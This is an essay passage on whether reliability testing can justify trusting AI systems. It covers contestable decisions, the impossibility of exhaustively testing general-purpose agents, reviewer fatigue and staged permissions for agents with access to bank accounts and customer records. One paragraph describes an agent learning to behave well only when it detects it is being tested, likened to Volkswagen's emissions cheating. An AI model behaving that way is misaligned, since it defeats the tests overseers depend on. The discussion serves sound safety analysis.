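Reliability does least to answer the argument that people should be able to contest decisions made about them. Most applicants need only a short statement of the deciding factors, provided it is true. The comparison with people is a poor guide here, because a person's explanation can be easy to understand but false. If a loan officer rejects an applicant because he dislikes her and then invents a respectable reason, she would waste her time arguing with it.

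### Systems with too many uses to test

The Swedish software did one job with one kind of image. A general-purpose agent, an AI model that carries out many kinds of task by itself, is much harder to evaluate this way. If it can choose among 20 actions at each step, a ten-step task allows more than ten trillion sequences of actions. A trial of the Swedish size for each of 1,000 tasks would require about 106 million participants. It would also take too long. The Swedish trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version.

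Deciding what such a trial should measure is also difficult. Wood and Rebera describe a military system that correctly identifies enemy soldiers as lawful targets but misses facts that make it wrong to attack them. Designers can't train the system on every fact that might matter, and testers can't check them all. Wood and Rebera want people with trained judgement to fill the gap, but they also call judgement a finite resource. A supervisor who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions every day will soon stop thinking hard about each one.

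Tests have another weakness if a system can tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. A mammogram looks the same whether or not it is part of a trial, so a network that reads mammograms has little opportunity to behave differently in one. An agent reads instructions, files and websites that may contain clues that it is being tested, and training could teach it to behave well only when it finds them. A long record of good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a mammography network. Better testing can help, since researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Monitors that read a network's internal activity are imperfect, but they could add evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

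Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can take responsibility for using opaque algorithms, because they already do so for using MRI scanners they don't fully understand. The comparison works for a hospital that uses screening software the way a trial tested it, since the hospital knows roughly how often the procedure fails. A company that gives an AI agent access to its bank accounts and customer records has no comparable failure rate. It could get closer to one by restricting the agent to a few tasks, requiring human approval for payments, and extending its powers only as evidence from each task accumulates.
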